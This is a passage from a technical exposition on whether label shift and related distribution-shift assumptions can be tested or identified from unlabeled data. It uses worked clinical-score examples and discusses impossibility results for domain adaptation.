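The last column of the table follows from linear independence, because an exact fit requires the new distribution of negatives to be a linear combination of the two source distributions. A normal distribution with variance 1 is a combination of N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) only if it is one of them, and the same holds for the exponentials. In the other two scenarios, only γ = 1 gives an exact fit, so a dip at any other γ reflects an approximate fit, whose error would be detectable with a large enough sample.

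### Why a better test would not help

Every test that uses the same data fails at γ = 2, so the failure is not due to a weakness of the Kolmogorov distance or the simulated p-value.

Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, describe a test as a function φ that assigns each possible data set a number between 0 and 1, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. An ordinary test uses only 0 and 1. A randomized test may also use values in between and then, in effect, toss a weighted coin. Here the data are n labeled source examples and m unlabeled target inputs, all independent, and the overall probability of rejection is

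P(reject) = E[φ(source examples, target inputs)].

The source examples have the distribution p(x,y) and the target inputs have the distribution q(x), so these two distributions determine the expectation.

Under any undetectable conditional shift, the input distribution q(x) equals, by definition, Σ_j π_j p(x|j) for some priors π. A second population with priors π and the old class-conditional distributions has the same q(x) and satisfies label shift, so a consistency test rejects with the same probability in both. A test of level α rejects with probability at most α whenever label shift holds, so the same bound applies under the undetectable shift. Its power is no better than that of a test that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability α.

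The argument holds for any sample sizes n and m. It also covers a sequential monitor, which examines each new patient and may raise an alarm at any time. The whole stream of inputs has the same distribution in both populations, so the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is also the same.

A test comparing the target scores with the unweighted source scores would nearly always reject in world B, but it would do so just as often in world A, so it is not a level-5% test of label shift.

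Statisticians know the general principle well. Plummer (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models*, proves that if two hypotheses share even one distribution of the data, any test's worst-case false-alarm rate and worst-case miss rate add up to at least one. In one of Plummer's simulations, a test had to decide which of two arbitrarily numbered components of a normal mixture had the larger mean, and the two error rates still added up to about one as the sample grew.

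*Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) explains that when the hypotheses overlap, no level-α test can guarantee power above α, though a test may still reject more often under some alternatives. For label shift, the power guaranteed across all violations is only α, but against a fixed shift that takes q(x) outside the set of mixtures, the power of a suitable test approaches 100% as the samples grow.

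Label shift is therefore partly testable, unlike some assumptions. Economists often estimate a treatment's effect with an instrumental variable, which must influence the outcome only through the treatment and be independent of unobserved causes. *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) proves that with a continuous treatment and no further restrictions, a valid instrument can generate every possible distribution of the observed variables, so even infinite data could not count against its validity. By contrast, the scores (0.46, 0.36, 0.18) would, with enough data, rule out every possible prevalence under label shift. Some other assumptions about distribution shift are compatible with any input distribution, as Gunsilius's unrestricted model is with any distribution of the observed variables.

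Swapping the hypotheses does not produce a test that can reliably confirm label shift. Drug regulators use equivalence tests, where the null hypothesis is that two treatments differ meaningfully, so rejecting it is positive evidence that they are similar. The corresponding test here would take a violation of label shift as its null hypothesis and confirm label shift by rejecting it. But every population that satisfies label shift has the same input distribution as some population that violates it, and the test uses only inputs. If it wrongly confirms label shift at most 5% of the time, it also confirms label shift at most 5% of the time when it is true.

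*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves a similar result for a function that describes how observational and experimental results differ. An equivalence test for whether this function stays within given bounds has no power against any alternative. The proof needs a sequence of distributions that violate the bounds and approach one that respects them, whereas a distribution that violates label shift can produce exactly the same unlabeled data as one that satisfies it.

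### How much a pass is worth

A pass is still evidence, because it makes the detectable violations less likely. Suppose that before the test an observer gives label shift a probability of 50%, a detectable conditional shift 30% and an undetectable one 20%. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 90% against the detectable shifts. The probability of a pass is then

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.695,

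and the probability of label shift after a pass is 0.475 / 0.695 = 68%.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a pass, with perfect power | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 50% | 68% | 71% | 8% |
| Detectable conditional shift | 30% | 4% | 0% | 89% |
| Undetectable conditional shift | 20% | 27% | 29% | 3% |

Even with perfect power against detectable shifts, a pass would raise the probability of label shift to only 71%. Repeated testing has the same limit. If the population doesn't change and a second, independent sample also passes, the probability reaches 71.1%, and further passes add almost nothing.

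Label shift and an undetectable shift produce a pass equally often, so a pass leaves the odds between them at 5 to 2 in favor of label shift. It also makes an undetectable shift more likely, because the probability that detectable shifts lose is divided between label shift and undetectable shifts.

This calculation uses only the fact that the test passed. The inputs can also change the odds if the observer expects label shift and undetectable shifts to produce different input distributions. When the fit implies that every patient is ill, as in the Gaussian scenario, a doctor may reasonably suspect that the healthy patients' scores have changed. But that suspicion relies on what the doctor already knows about prevalence, because the fit is perfect.

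The 20% may be far too high for an exact coincidence when the test uses the full inputs and a very large sample. The possible distributions of three scores form a triangle, and those that label shift allows form a line segment inside it. There is no special reason for a change in the patients to move the distribution exactly onto that segment. This objection is much weaker when the test uses only the classifier's output or a limited number of patients. It does not apply when doctors merely change the diagnostic criteria, because the distribution of inputs is then still the one that label shift produced.

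### What the classifier's output hides

Many monitors record only the predicted class. With k classes, the estimated priors π then solve C π = μ, a system of k equations in k unknowns, where C is the confusion matrix and μ is the vector of prediction rates. If C is invertible, a solution exists for every possible μ. Its entries sum to one because each column of C does. The only visible sign that the label shift assumption has failed is therefore a negative entry in π.

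If 46% of people have low scores, 36% have mid scores and 18% have high scores, an observer who assumes label shift would calculate incompatible prevalences of 40%, 160% and 16% from the three groups. The classifier combines low and mid scores into one prediction and flags the 18% with high scores, so the observer gets a prevalence of 16% and has no second estimate to compare it with. Any flagged share from 10% to 60% would pass in the same way. In general, r possible outputs and k classes leave r − k equations to check the assumption, and hard predictions leave none because r = k.

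Applying the kernel check to the predicted classes would not help either. The estimated weights are the ones that make the reweighted source predictions match the target predictions. If the estimation and the comparison use the same labeled source sample, the distance is exactly zero unless someone has altered the weights.

A more accurate classifier makes the test easier to pass, even when label shift does not hold. Suppose there are three classes and the classifier is right 80% of the time on each, with its errors spread evenly over the other two. The possible prediction rates form a triangle, and the rates consistent with label shift form a smaller triangle inside it, with 49% of its area. At 95% accuracy, the smaller triangle covers 86% of the area. If the classifier made no errors on the source data, every set of prediction rates would pass.

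Standard practice often removes the one remaining warning, an impossible estimate such as a negative class proportion. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining, because training with a negative weight would favor errors. For several classes, Vaz and colleagues replace an impossible estimate with the nearest vector of valid priors, which reduces its squared error. Both steps are sensible if label shift holds, since sampling error alone can produce a negative estimate for a rare class. But anyone checking the assumption should first look at the raw estimate and its standard error. If the three-score classifier flagged 5% of a very large sample, the raw estimate would be −10%, and no mixture of the source classes could explain that flag rate.

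Lecestre recommends estimating the priors from a predictor that outputs class probabilities, because it carries more information than one that outputs only a class. Probabilities take many values, so their distribution can also be used to test label shift, but the test can still miss violations. When label shift holds, the exact source probabilities contain all the information in the input about the priors, but checking label shift may require the rest of the input as well. Suppose that images with a mid-range score show one of two patterns, and that each pattern is equally common among healthy and ill people with that score. The classifier correctly gives both patterns the same probability of illness. If a new scanner produces only one of them, the class-conditional distributions change and the full images would reveal it, but the distribution of probabilities does not change.

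Testing only a one-dimensional output loses some information, but Lipton and colleagues prefer it because two-sample tests become much harder as the number of dimensions grows. A test on the output may detect a modest change that a test on whole images would miss, but it has no power against changes that leave the output's distribution within the allowed set.

### Near-mixtures and limited samples

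With a finite sample, a shift can go unnoticed even if it is not exactly undetectable. The table below illustrates this for the Gaussian scenario. The share of positives is estimated by matching the mean score, and the gap is the Kolmogorov distance between the target distribution and the nearest mixture of source classes. As a rough guide, the last column gives the number of target scores, m, at which the gap equals the 5% critical value of the ordinary Kolmogorov test, 1.36/√m, if the source distributions are known exactly.

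| Mean of target negatives | Estimated share of positives | True share | Gap | Target scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | label shift holds |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.041 | about 1,100 |
| 1.9 | 98% | 60% | 0.0076 | about 32,000 |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 0 | no number suffices |
| 3 | 100% (cut from 120%) | 60% | 0.153 | about 80 |

The estimate gets worse as the mean moves from 0 to 2, but the gap first grows and then shrinks. At 1.9, the estimate is wrong by 38 percentage points, yet data from a clinic with 5,000 patients would probably pass the test comfortably. The number of scores needed to detect the gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Plummer describes the same kind of dependence near the boundary between two hypotheses, where what a test can detect depends on both the sample size and the distance to the boundary.

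A 1955 theorem by Kraft, which Bertanha and Moreira restate, limits how well any test can distinguish two hypotheses. The limit depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A test whose power against every alternative exceeds its false-alarm rate by at least ε exists if and only if every mixture of distributions in one hypothesis is at least ε away from every mixture in the other.

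If a single shift leaves the distribution of one target input within δ of a mixture of source classes, then the distributions of m independent inputs from the target and from the mixture are within mδ of each other, and no level-α test has power above α + mδ. With the mean at 1.9, δ is about 0.015, so a 5% test on ten patients has at most 20% power. For larger samples this bound becomes too loose to be useful, and the estimates in the table are more informative.

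Lipton and colleagues suggest that label shift may still be a good approximation in finite samples when it is not exactly true. Lecestre's results support this when a small share of the target inputs comes from an unrelated distribution and the rest satisfy label shift. The harm to the maximum-likelihood estimate of the priors then depends only on the size of that share. But a good fit does not show that the share is small. With the mean at 1.9, the mixture approximates the inputs very well even though all the negatives, 40% of the population, have changed, and it is badly wrong about the labels.

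### What a rejection establishes

A rejection is stronger evidence than a pass. In the Bayesian example, it lowers the probability of label shift from 50% to 8%. If the test is valid and the samples are random draws from the two populations, a rejection means the target inputs probably do not come from any mixture of the source classes. In that case, at least one class-conditional distribution has changed, or the target contains a class that the source lacked.

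A rejection does not show which class changed. The scores (0.46, 0.36, 0.18) arise if healthy people score as before, the prevalence is 40% and ill people score (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). They also arise if ill people score as before, the prevalence is 20% and healthy people score (0.55, 0.375, 0.075). The classifier's accuracy is 66% in the first case and 86% in the second, compared with 84% in the source, so the clinic cannot tell from a rejection whether the classifier has got worse. With millions of records, a test may also reject because of a difference within classes far too small to matter for any patient.

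Testing directly whether the class-conditional distributions have changed requires some target labels. In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) take labeled samples from both populations and randomly reshuffle the marks "source" and "target" among examples of the same class. If the distributions within classes have not changed, the reshuffled data should look like the real data. The test controls false alarms and can detect the shifts in worlds B, C and D.

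Even with labels, the null hypothesis determines what a rejection means. In *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, Choi (2026) considers a practitioner who fixes a label-shift correction in advance and then sees target labels one at a time. After each label, the method multiplies a running score by the probability the corrected model gave that label, divided by the probability the uncorrected model gave it. If the uncorrected model is right, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so a score above 20 counts as confirmation. Choi notes that this does not show that the correction is the right size.

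In the three-score example, suppose the clinic corrects the classifier's probabilities for a prevalence of 40%. In world A, where this correction is exactly right, the score would cross the threshold after roughly 44 labeled patients. In world B, where the true prevalence is 60%, the score would cross it after only about 11, because the uncorrected model's probabilities are even further from the true ones.

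## Other shift assumptions that fit the same inputs and give different answers

A clinic that sees the scores (0.46, 0.24, 0.30) could assume covariate shift instead of label shift. Each score would then carry the same probability of illness as in the source: 0.034 at a low score, 0.273 at a mid score and 0.6 at a high score. The prevalence would be

0.46 × 0.034 + 0.24 × 0.273 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 26.1%,

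and the classifier's accuracy 79.9%. Under label shift, the figures are 40% and 78.0%.

The accuracies are close, but the errors differ. Out of 1,000 people, the classifier misses 160 ill people under label shift and 81 under covariate shift. Of the 300 people it flags, 60 are healthy under label shift and 120 under covariate shift.

If covariate shift is true, the distribution of scores has changed within both classes, to (0.60, 0.24, 0.16) for healthy people and (0.06, 0.25, 0.69) for ill people. This is another conditional shift that the clinic can't detect from unlabeled data, because the combined distribution of the two groups still fits label shift exactly.

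The gap between the two prevalences follows a simple formula. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, proves that when the inputs of two classes fit label shift exactly,

covariate shift estimate = (1 − R²) × old prevalence + R² × label shift estimate.

Here R² is the variance of the source probability of illness across people, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the old prevalence. It is 0 if the inputs carry no information about the class and 1 if they determine it. In the example it is 0.307, so covariate shift gives only 30.7% of the 20-point rise, for a prevalence of 26.1%. With a nearly perfect test, R² would be close to 1 and the two assumptions would give nearly the same prevalence.

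The choice of shift assumption matters a great deal when predictors are weak. Tasche gives the example of a fictitious mortgage portfolio, where R² is only 7.7%. The portfolio lost about 2.5% of its value last year, and the share of lending in which the loan exceeds the value of the property has since risen from 10.3% to 13.3%. The forecast loss for this year is 2.8% under covariate shift and 7.1% with the maximum-likelihood estimator, which suits label shift. Tasche suggests that where causes are unclear, as in credit risk, analysts might calculate both figures to gauge the range of possible outcomes. That is sensible, but the true value can fall outside the two figures. In the three-score example, World B has a prevalence of 60%, well outside the range from 26.1% to 40%.

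Under covariate shift, the answer also depends on how the developers assembled their source data. If they had oversampled ill people to make up half of the source, the same target scores would imply a prevalence of 45.9% under covariate shift, but still 40% under label shift.

### When unlabeled inputs determine accuracy

Proposition 1 of Garg and colleagues' 2022 paper states that if a classifier can be any function of the input, its accuracy in the target is identifiable if and only if an observer's assumptions, together with p(x,y) and q(x), uniquely determine the label probabilities q(y|x).

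One direction is easy. If q(y|x) is known, we can calculate how often the classifier is right at each input and average over q(x). For the other direction, suppose that two functions, η and η′, both remain possible as the probability of illness at each input. Take a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever η is larger and "ill" wherever η′ is larger. Wherever they differ, this classifier makes more errors if η is true. Its two possible error rates differ by

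Σ_x q(x) |η(x) − η′(x)|,

which is greater than zero, so its accuracy is not identifiable.

In the three-score example, label shift gives a higher probability of illness than covariate shift at every score. The classifier in the proof therefore labels everyone healthy. Its accuracy is 60% under label shift and 73.9% under covariate shift, a gap of 13.9 points. The gap for the clinic's classifier is 1.9 points.

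An assumption can determine the accuracy of one particular classifier without determining each label probability, because that accuracy is a single weighted sum of those probabilities. But a method that estimates accuracy for any function of the input needs the full q(y|x), which is also enough to build the best possible classifier. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the optimal predictor.

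Han and colleagues likewise require an assumption that identifies q(y|x) for prediction sets to guarantee useful coverage of every class without target labels.

Garg and colleagues show as a corollary that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that uses only p(x,y) and q(x) returns one estimate for each such pair, but several true accuracies may be possible for the same pair. In their example, the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1 and different means. The target is a mixture of the same two distributions with new weights, so it fits both label shift and covariate shift.

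Write φ_0 and φ_1 for the two class densities, α for the source share of class 0 and β for its weight in the target mixture. The difference between the classifier's error rates under the two assumptions works out as

error under covariate shift − error under label shift = (α − β) × (∫ φ_0 φ_1 / p over inputs labeled 1 − ∫ φ_0 φ_1 / p over inputs labeled 0),

where p is the source input density. Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but this rests on a wrong sign in their derivation. With equal source classes and a threshold halfway between the means, the two integrals cancel.

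For example, suppose the means are 0 and 2, the source classes are equally common, and class 1 has a weight of 80% in the target mixture. A classifier with a threshold of 1 has an error rate of 15.9% under both assumptions, even though the share of class 1 is 80% under label shift and about 67% under covariate shift. With a threshold of 0.5, the error rate is 11.5% under label shift and 18.2% under covariate shift. The corollary still holds after the correction because it needs only one classifier whose error rate differs between the two assumptions.

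### What accuracy estimators assume

Some popular estimators rely on an assumption about the shift without stating it. A common one is average confidence, which is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer, averaged over the target inputs. If those probabilities are correct in the source, average confidence equals the accuracy under covariate shift, which is 79.9% in the three-score example.

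Garg and colleagues propose a different estimator, average thresholded confidence. It works in two steps:

1. On labeled source data, find a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On target inputs, report the share above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

In the three-score example, the source error rate is 16%, and the classifier is least confident about the 20% of people with high scores. The threshold must therefore fall within this group, with four fifths of its members below it. In the target data, 30% of people have high scores, so if we split the tied cases at random, the estimated error is 0.8 × 30% = 24% and the estimated accuracy is 76%. The estimate is the same in worlds A, B, C and D, where the true accuracies are 78%, 62%, 74% and 0%.

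The estimator did much better on real benchmarks than this might suggest. For one network tested on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, one version of the estimator was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for the best competing method. The errors were larger when the target contained subgroups missing from the training data. On one benchmark of living things, the average error rose from 4.2 points with familiar subgroups to 11.4 with new ones, although the best competitor was off by 23.5.

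These results show that the threshold carried over well under the shifts in the benchmarks. They do not contradict the corollary, and Garg and colleagues describe a simple case in which the estimator fails. Their toy classifier uses one reliable feature and one spurious feature, which merely correlates with the class. The estimator converges to the true accuracy when the spurious correlation changes, but overestimates it when the reliable feature's range shrinks within each class, which is a conditional shift.

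### An exact fit where label shift fails

Suppose the clinic instead sees low, mid and high scores in the proportions (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). With enough data, these proportions rule out label shift, because no single prevalence fits all three. The low scores would require a prevalence of 67%, the mid scores 300%, and the high scores 20%.

The same inputs also fit a weaker assumption than label shift, which is that the ratio of the two class-conditional probabilities, p(x|ill)/p(x|healthy), is the same in the target as in the source. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, calls this assumption "invariant density ratio". In the source, the ratio, written λ(x), is 1/7 at a low score, 1.5 at a mid score and 6 at a high score. The class-conditional distributions may change, but a given score must remain equally strong evidence of illness. Label shift is a special case,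 because keeping both distributions the same also keeps their ratio the same.

For any candidate prevalence π, the assumption leaves only one way to divide the target inputs between the classes:

q(x|healthy) = q(x) / (1 − π + πλ(x)),

q(x|ill) = λ(x) q(x) / (1 − π + πλ(x)).

Weighted by 1 − π and π, these always add up to q(x). The only remaining requirement is that each of them sums to one, which holds when

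Σ_x q(x) (λ(x) − 1) / (1 − π + πλ(x)) = 0.

The maximum-likelihood estimator for label shift also solves this equation. Tasche's exact-fit theorem from 2014 generalizes this to any number of classes. If the maximum-likelihood equations have a solution with a positive weight for every class, then the target input distribution is exactly a mixture of some new class-conditional distributions with the old ratios. This decomposition is unique under a linear independence condition.

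For the score distribution (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), the solution is a prevalence of 53%. The score distribution is then about (0.55, 0.395, 0.055) for healthy people and about (0.08, 0.59, 0.33) for ill people, and the classifier's accuracy is 62%. Covariate shift also fits the overall distribution but gives a prevalence of 27% and an accuracy of 77%.

The fit does not depend on a coincidence in the numbers. With two classes, a solution strictly between 0% and 100% exists exactly when λ(x) and 1/λ(x) both average more than one over the target inputs. Because λ(x) averages exactly one among the source's healthy people, the first condition fails only if the target inputs look, on this measure, at least as healthy as a population in which nobody is ill. For example, it fails for the score distribution (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), where λ(x) averages 0.86. Likewise, the second condition fails only if the target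 inputs look, as measured by 1/λ(x), at least as ill as a population in which everyone is ill. About 74% of the triangle of possible score distributions satisfies both conditions, while label shift allows only a line segment.

The confusion-matrix estimator uses only the share of people the classifier flags in deployment, 20%, and returns a prevalence of 20%. Maximum likelihood returns 53%. The two would agree under an undetectable conditional shift, so a disagreement this large suggests that label shift does not hold. Tasche (2017) judges such estimators by Fisher consistency, meaning that they give the right answer when applied to the whole population. Both are Fisher consistent under label shift, but an estimator that is Fisher consistent under one type of shift may not be under another.

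If the density ratio has stayed the same, the failure of label shift may do little harm. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, points out that label shift and an invariant density ratio give the same probability of each class given the input, provided that the class priors are the same. A clinic that ignores the misfit and uses maximum likelihood therefore gives a patient with a mid score a 63% chance of illness, as it would if it assumed only an invariant ratio. The misfit matters if the clinic wants to know the current distribution of scores among ill people, because label shift assumes that this distribution hasn't changed.

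But an exact fit is not evidence that the density ratio stayed the same. The scores (0.46, 0.36, 0.18) from the previous section arose in two cases, one with a prevalence of 40% and the other with 20%. An invariant density ratio also fits them exactly, with a prevalence of 29%.

### General conditional shift and factorizable joint shift

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, arrive at what is in effect the same assumption from another direction. They require one common function h to describe how every class has changed:

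q(x|y) = h(x) p(x|y) for every class y.

Dividing this equation for one class by the equation for another cancels h and leaves the old density ratio. In the worked example, h is about 0.79 at a low score, 1.98 at a mid score and 0.55 at a high score, so mid scores have become almost twice as common among both healthy and ill people.

Lang and Liu prove that the target distribution and h are identifiable under three further conditions: the source class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, every class occurs in the target, and multiplying each of those source distributions by h gives another probability distribution. Much of the identifiability comes from the last condition, which requires h to average to one among the source's healthy people and also among its ill people.

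They motivate their assumption with COVID-19, after which the symptoms of patients with a known disease may have changed. Such a change may not multiply the frequency of each symptom by the same factor in every disease group, and measurement changes often won't. If a new device recorded half of all low scores as mid, the ratio at a mid score would fall from 1.5 to about 0.64, because many healthy people would now have mid scores.

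Selection is a more natural source of a common factor. Suppose the prevalence changes, and a referral rule then admits people according to their scores alone, so that a share s(x) of those with score x reaches the clinic. The first step is a label shift and the second a covariate shift. Their combination is a factorizable joint shift, which means that

q(x,y) / p(x,y) = u(x) v(y)

for some function u of the input and some function v of the class. Tasche's 2026 paper credits Dong and colleagues with the observation that every factorizable joint shift is such a sequence, and extends it from classes to labels of any kind, including numbers.

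The referral rule doesn't usually preserve the density ratio. If it admits a larger share of the ill than of the healthy, then q(x|ill)/q(x|healthy) equals λ(x) times a constant other than one. The earlier example with rescaled odds showed that for each prevalence, some value of this constant fits the inputs, so the inputs alone cannot determine the prevalence.

Setting the constant to one restores a unique answer, if a fit exists. This assumes that the selection rule admits the same share of each class. Tasche's 2026 paper expresses the constraint by requiring u to average to one within each class, the same condition Lang and Liu place on h. The clinic would need to know something about its referrals to justify this assumption, because other constants fit the inputs equally well.

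### Which assumptions the inputs can refute

The assumptions so far differ in how much they allow. The table compares them for two classes and the two sets of scores.

| Assumption | What stays the same | Inputs that would refute it | Prevalence for (0.46, 0.24, 0.30) | Prevalence for (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Probability of each class at each input | None, if every target input can occur in the source | 26.1% | 26.7% |
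| Factorizable joint shift | Density ratio, up to a constant | None, under the same condition | Anything between 0% and 100% | Anything between 0% and 100% |
| Invariant density ratio | Density ratio | Only those more extreme than a source class, as measured by λ | 40% | 53% |
| Label shift | Both class-conditional distributions | Any that are not a mixture of the source classes | 40% | No fit |

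The covariate shift assumption fits any set of target inputs because it only requires the label probabilities for each input to stay the same as in the source. Inputs that never occurred in the source don't contradict the assumption, but the source provides no label probabilities for them.

Counting free numbers explains much of the rest. A distribution over three scores has two free numbers. Under label shift, only the prevalence can vary, so the assumption cannot fit most distributions. Under an invariant density ratio, h can vary too. It must satisfy two equations, which leaves it one free number and brings the total to two, the same as in the data. The difference is even greater for whole images, because label shift between two classes still has only one free number, while h is a function of the whole image.

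Unlabeled inputs cannot refute covariate shift, so a perfect fit is not evidence for it. An assumption that the inputs could refute has at least passed a test when it fits them. Tasche's 2014 paper finds that unlabeled inputs cannot decide between covariate shift and an invariant density ratio when both fit, and recommends turning to causal considerations, which have to come from outside those inputs.

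### Shifts confined to known subgroups

Sparse joint shift, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2022 and Tasche analyzes in a 2023 paper on invariance assumptions, is another way to relax label shift. It lets the classes and a few features that the observer can name, such as age group and sex, change together in any way. Among people of the same class, age group and sex, the rest of the input must keep its old distribution. In effect, label shift has to hold separately within each subgroup defined by age group and sex.

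Suppose a test detects 80% of ill older people but only 40% of ill younger people, and that it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people of either age. Half of the population is young, and in the source 20% of each age group is ill. Pooled over both groups, the test detects 60% of ill people, like the three-score classifier. In the target, it flags 28% of younger people and 24% of older people, and the age mix is the same as before. The estimates by group are

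younger: (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 60%,

older: (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%,

for an overall prevalence of 40%. The pooled estimate would be (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 32%.

If label shift held for the whole input, including age, the two methods would agree, so Tasche suggests comparing them to test that assumption. Here the comparison would reveal a violation that the pooled flag rate of 26% does not show. But it cannot identify what changed, because the same flag rates occur if the prevalence is still 20% in both groups and the false-positive rate among younger people has risen from 10% to 25%.

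Sparse joint shift is identifiable only if the rest of the input distinguishes the classes within every subgroup. In the example, the test must flag ill people at a different rate from healthy people in both age groups. The set of features allowed to shift must also be small. If it included the entire three-value score, no other input would remain to distinguish the classes, and every point in the cube would qualify.

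The choice of features matters less when enough information about the class remains after stratifying. Tasche restates a theorem by Chen and colleagues that if two sparse joint shifts stratify by different features but produce the same inputs, they are the same shift, provided that the classes remain distinguishable after stratifying by both sets of features at once. This rules out other sparse joint shifts as explanations, but not the rise in false positives described above. How to find features that make the assumption true, when theory does not supply them, is an open problem.

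Without labels, an observer can still check whether the inputs within each subgroup have the same distribution as in the source. If they do, and the identifiability condition holds, sparse joint shift and covariate shift both lead to the conclusion that only the mix of subgroups has changed and each input still has its old label probabilities. In the example, the distribution of inputs has changed within a subgroup, since the test used to flag 16% of younger people and now flags 28%.

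*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) focuses on changes in class probability within subgroups, which it calls conditional probability shift. In its example, the population is half young and half old. A disease affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in the source, but 10% and 50% in the target. The overall prevalence is 30% in both, so an estimator that corrects only for a change in overall prevalence makes no correction.

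The difference matters for individual patients. If a test detects 60% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both age groups, a younger person who tests positive has a 60% chance of disease in the source but only a 40% chance in the target. For an older person who tests positive, the chance rises from 80% to 86%.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate such changes by assuming that the target probability of each class follows a logistic regression on the chosen features. They fit the regression by alternating between estimating the missing labels and updating the coefficients. The regression lets them use features such as exact age without dividing people into groups, but it requires a further assumption about the shape of the relationship between the features and the class probability.

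They tested the method on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients. For chronic lung disease, they sampled a source in which 10% of patients in each age group, under and over 60, had the disease, and a target in which 80% of the older patients had it. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.52 without correction, 0.64 with a maximum likelihood correction that assumes label shift, and 0.84 with their method. In some other settings, the existing method for sparse joint shift did better than theirs.

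The sampling guaranteed that the disease looked the same within each age group, apart from chance, so the result shows what the correction can achieve when its assumption is true. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave the effect of small violations for future work.

### Identifiable in principle, uncertain in practice

Even when a shift assumption is correct, the inputs may not determine the answer. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) gives an example where inputs and labels are independent in the source data. A change in the label frequencies then does not change the input distribution, so the inputs cannot reveal it.

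The paper uses the term weak identification for cases like the near-mixtures of the previous section, where only a very large sample would separate substantially different shifts. In the mortgage portfolio, for example, R² is 7.7%, so any change in the covariate shift forecast changes the label shift forecast by about 13 times as much. A sampling error of 0.1 percentage points in the covariate shift forecast becomes an error of 1.3 points in the label shift forecast.

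When the label has more possible values than the input, assuming label shift may not be enough to determine the label distribution. In an example from Tasche's 2026 paper, the label is a real number and the input is a single yes-or-no feature, whose frequency rises from about 16% in the source data to 40% in the target data. Tasche assumes label shift and runs a generalized version of the maximum-likelihood algorithm from three starting guesses. All three runs reproduce the 40% almost perfectly but end with visibly different label distributions. The frequency of one yes-or-no feature cannot determine a whole curve, just as linear independence fails when there are more classes than possible inputs. Tasche notes that the source distribution is the obvious starting guess, though nothing in the target inputs favors it over the others.

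## Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means learning a classifier for the target from labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs. In the earlier examples, the clinic mostly kept its classifier and wanted to know how well the classifier was doing. A domain adaptation algorithm can change the classifier, but it has no more data than the clinic had.

Domain adaptation can fail for two reasons. The best target classifier may not be identifiable, because two populations that need different classifiers produce the same data. Or it may be identifiable, but only from samples too large to collect. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) groups both kinds of result as "hardness results", although more data of the same kind can solve only the second problem.

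Worlds B and C of the three-score example show how the first obstacle affects learning. The best classifier for world B labels mid and high scores as ill. It is 70% accurate there but 62% accurate in world C. The best classifier for world C labels everyone healthy, and is 80% accurate there but 40% accurate in world B. An algorithm cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it may choose the wrong classifier. The clinic's old classifier, which labels only high scores as ill, is 8 points less accurate than the best in world B and 6 points less accurate in world C. No other fixed rule has a smaller worst-case shortfall.

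### Three assumptions and two theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that researchers often used to justify domain adaptation. Two refer to a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers from which an algorithm chooses, such as all cutoffs on a score.

- **Close input distributions.** For any two classifiers in H, the share of inputs on which they disagree is nearly the same in the source and the target. Write d for the largest difference between these shares.
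- **One classifier that is good on both.** Some classifier in H has low error in the source and in the target. Write λ for the smallest possible sum of the two errors.
- **Covariate shift.** Each input has the same label probabilities in both populations.

Earlier work had shown that every classifier h in H satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ.

If d and λ are both small, an algorithm can train on the source and ignore the target inputs. Unlabeled samples are enough to estimate d but not λ, because λ depends on the target labels.

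Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift combined with only a small λ, or only a small d, is not enough for domain adaptation. In both cases, for every algorithm and sample size, some target labeling satisfies the two assumptions but gives the algorithm an error rate of at least 50%, with probability at least 50%.

To make d small, the construction uses 100 evenly spaced points on a line. The source consists of the 50 odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the 50 even-numbered points. Each classifier in H has a cutoff and gives label 1 to points below it and label 0 to the rest. Two classifiers disagree only on the interval between their cutoffs. Because odd and even points alternate, their counts in any interval differ by at most one, so d is 1/50. Using more points makes d as small as we like.

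Now suppose the target points either all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no input occurs in both populations. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its classifier labels each target point correctly in exactly one of them. The two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

Every neighboring source point has label 0, but concluding from this that the target labels are also 0 relies on the further assumption that nearby inputs tend to share a label. Requiring a small λ would lead to the same conclusion here, because λ is 0 if every target label is 0 and 1 if every target label is 1.

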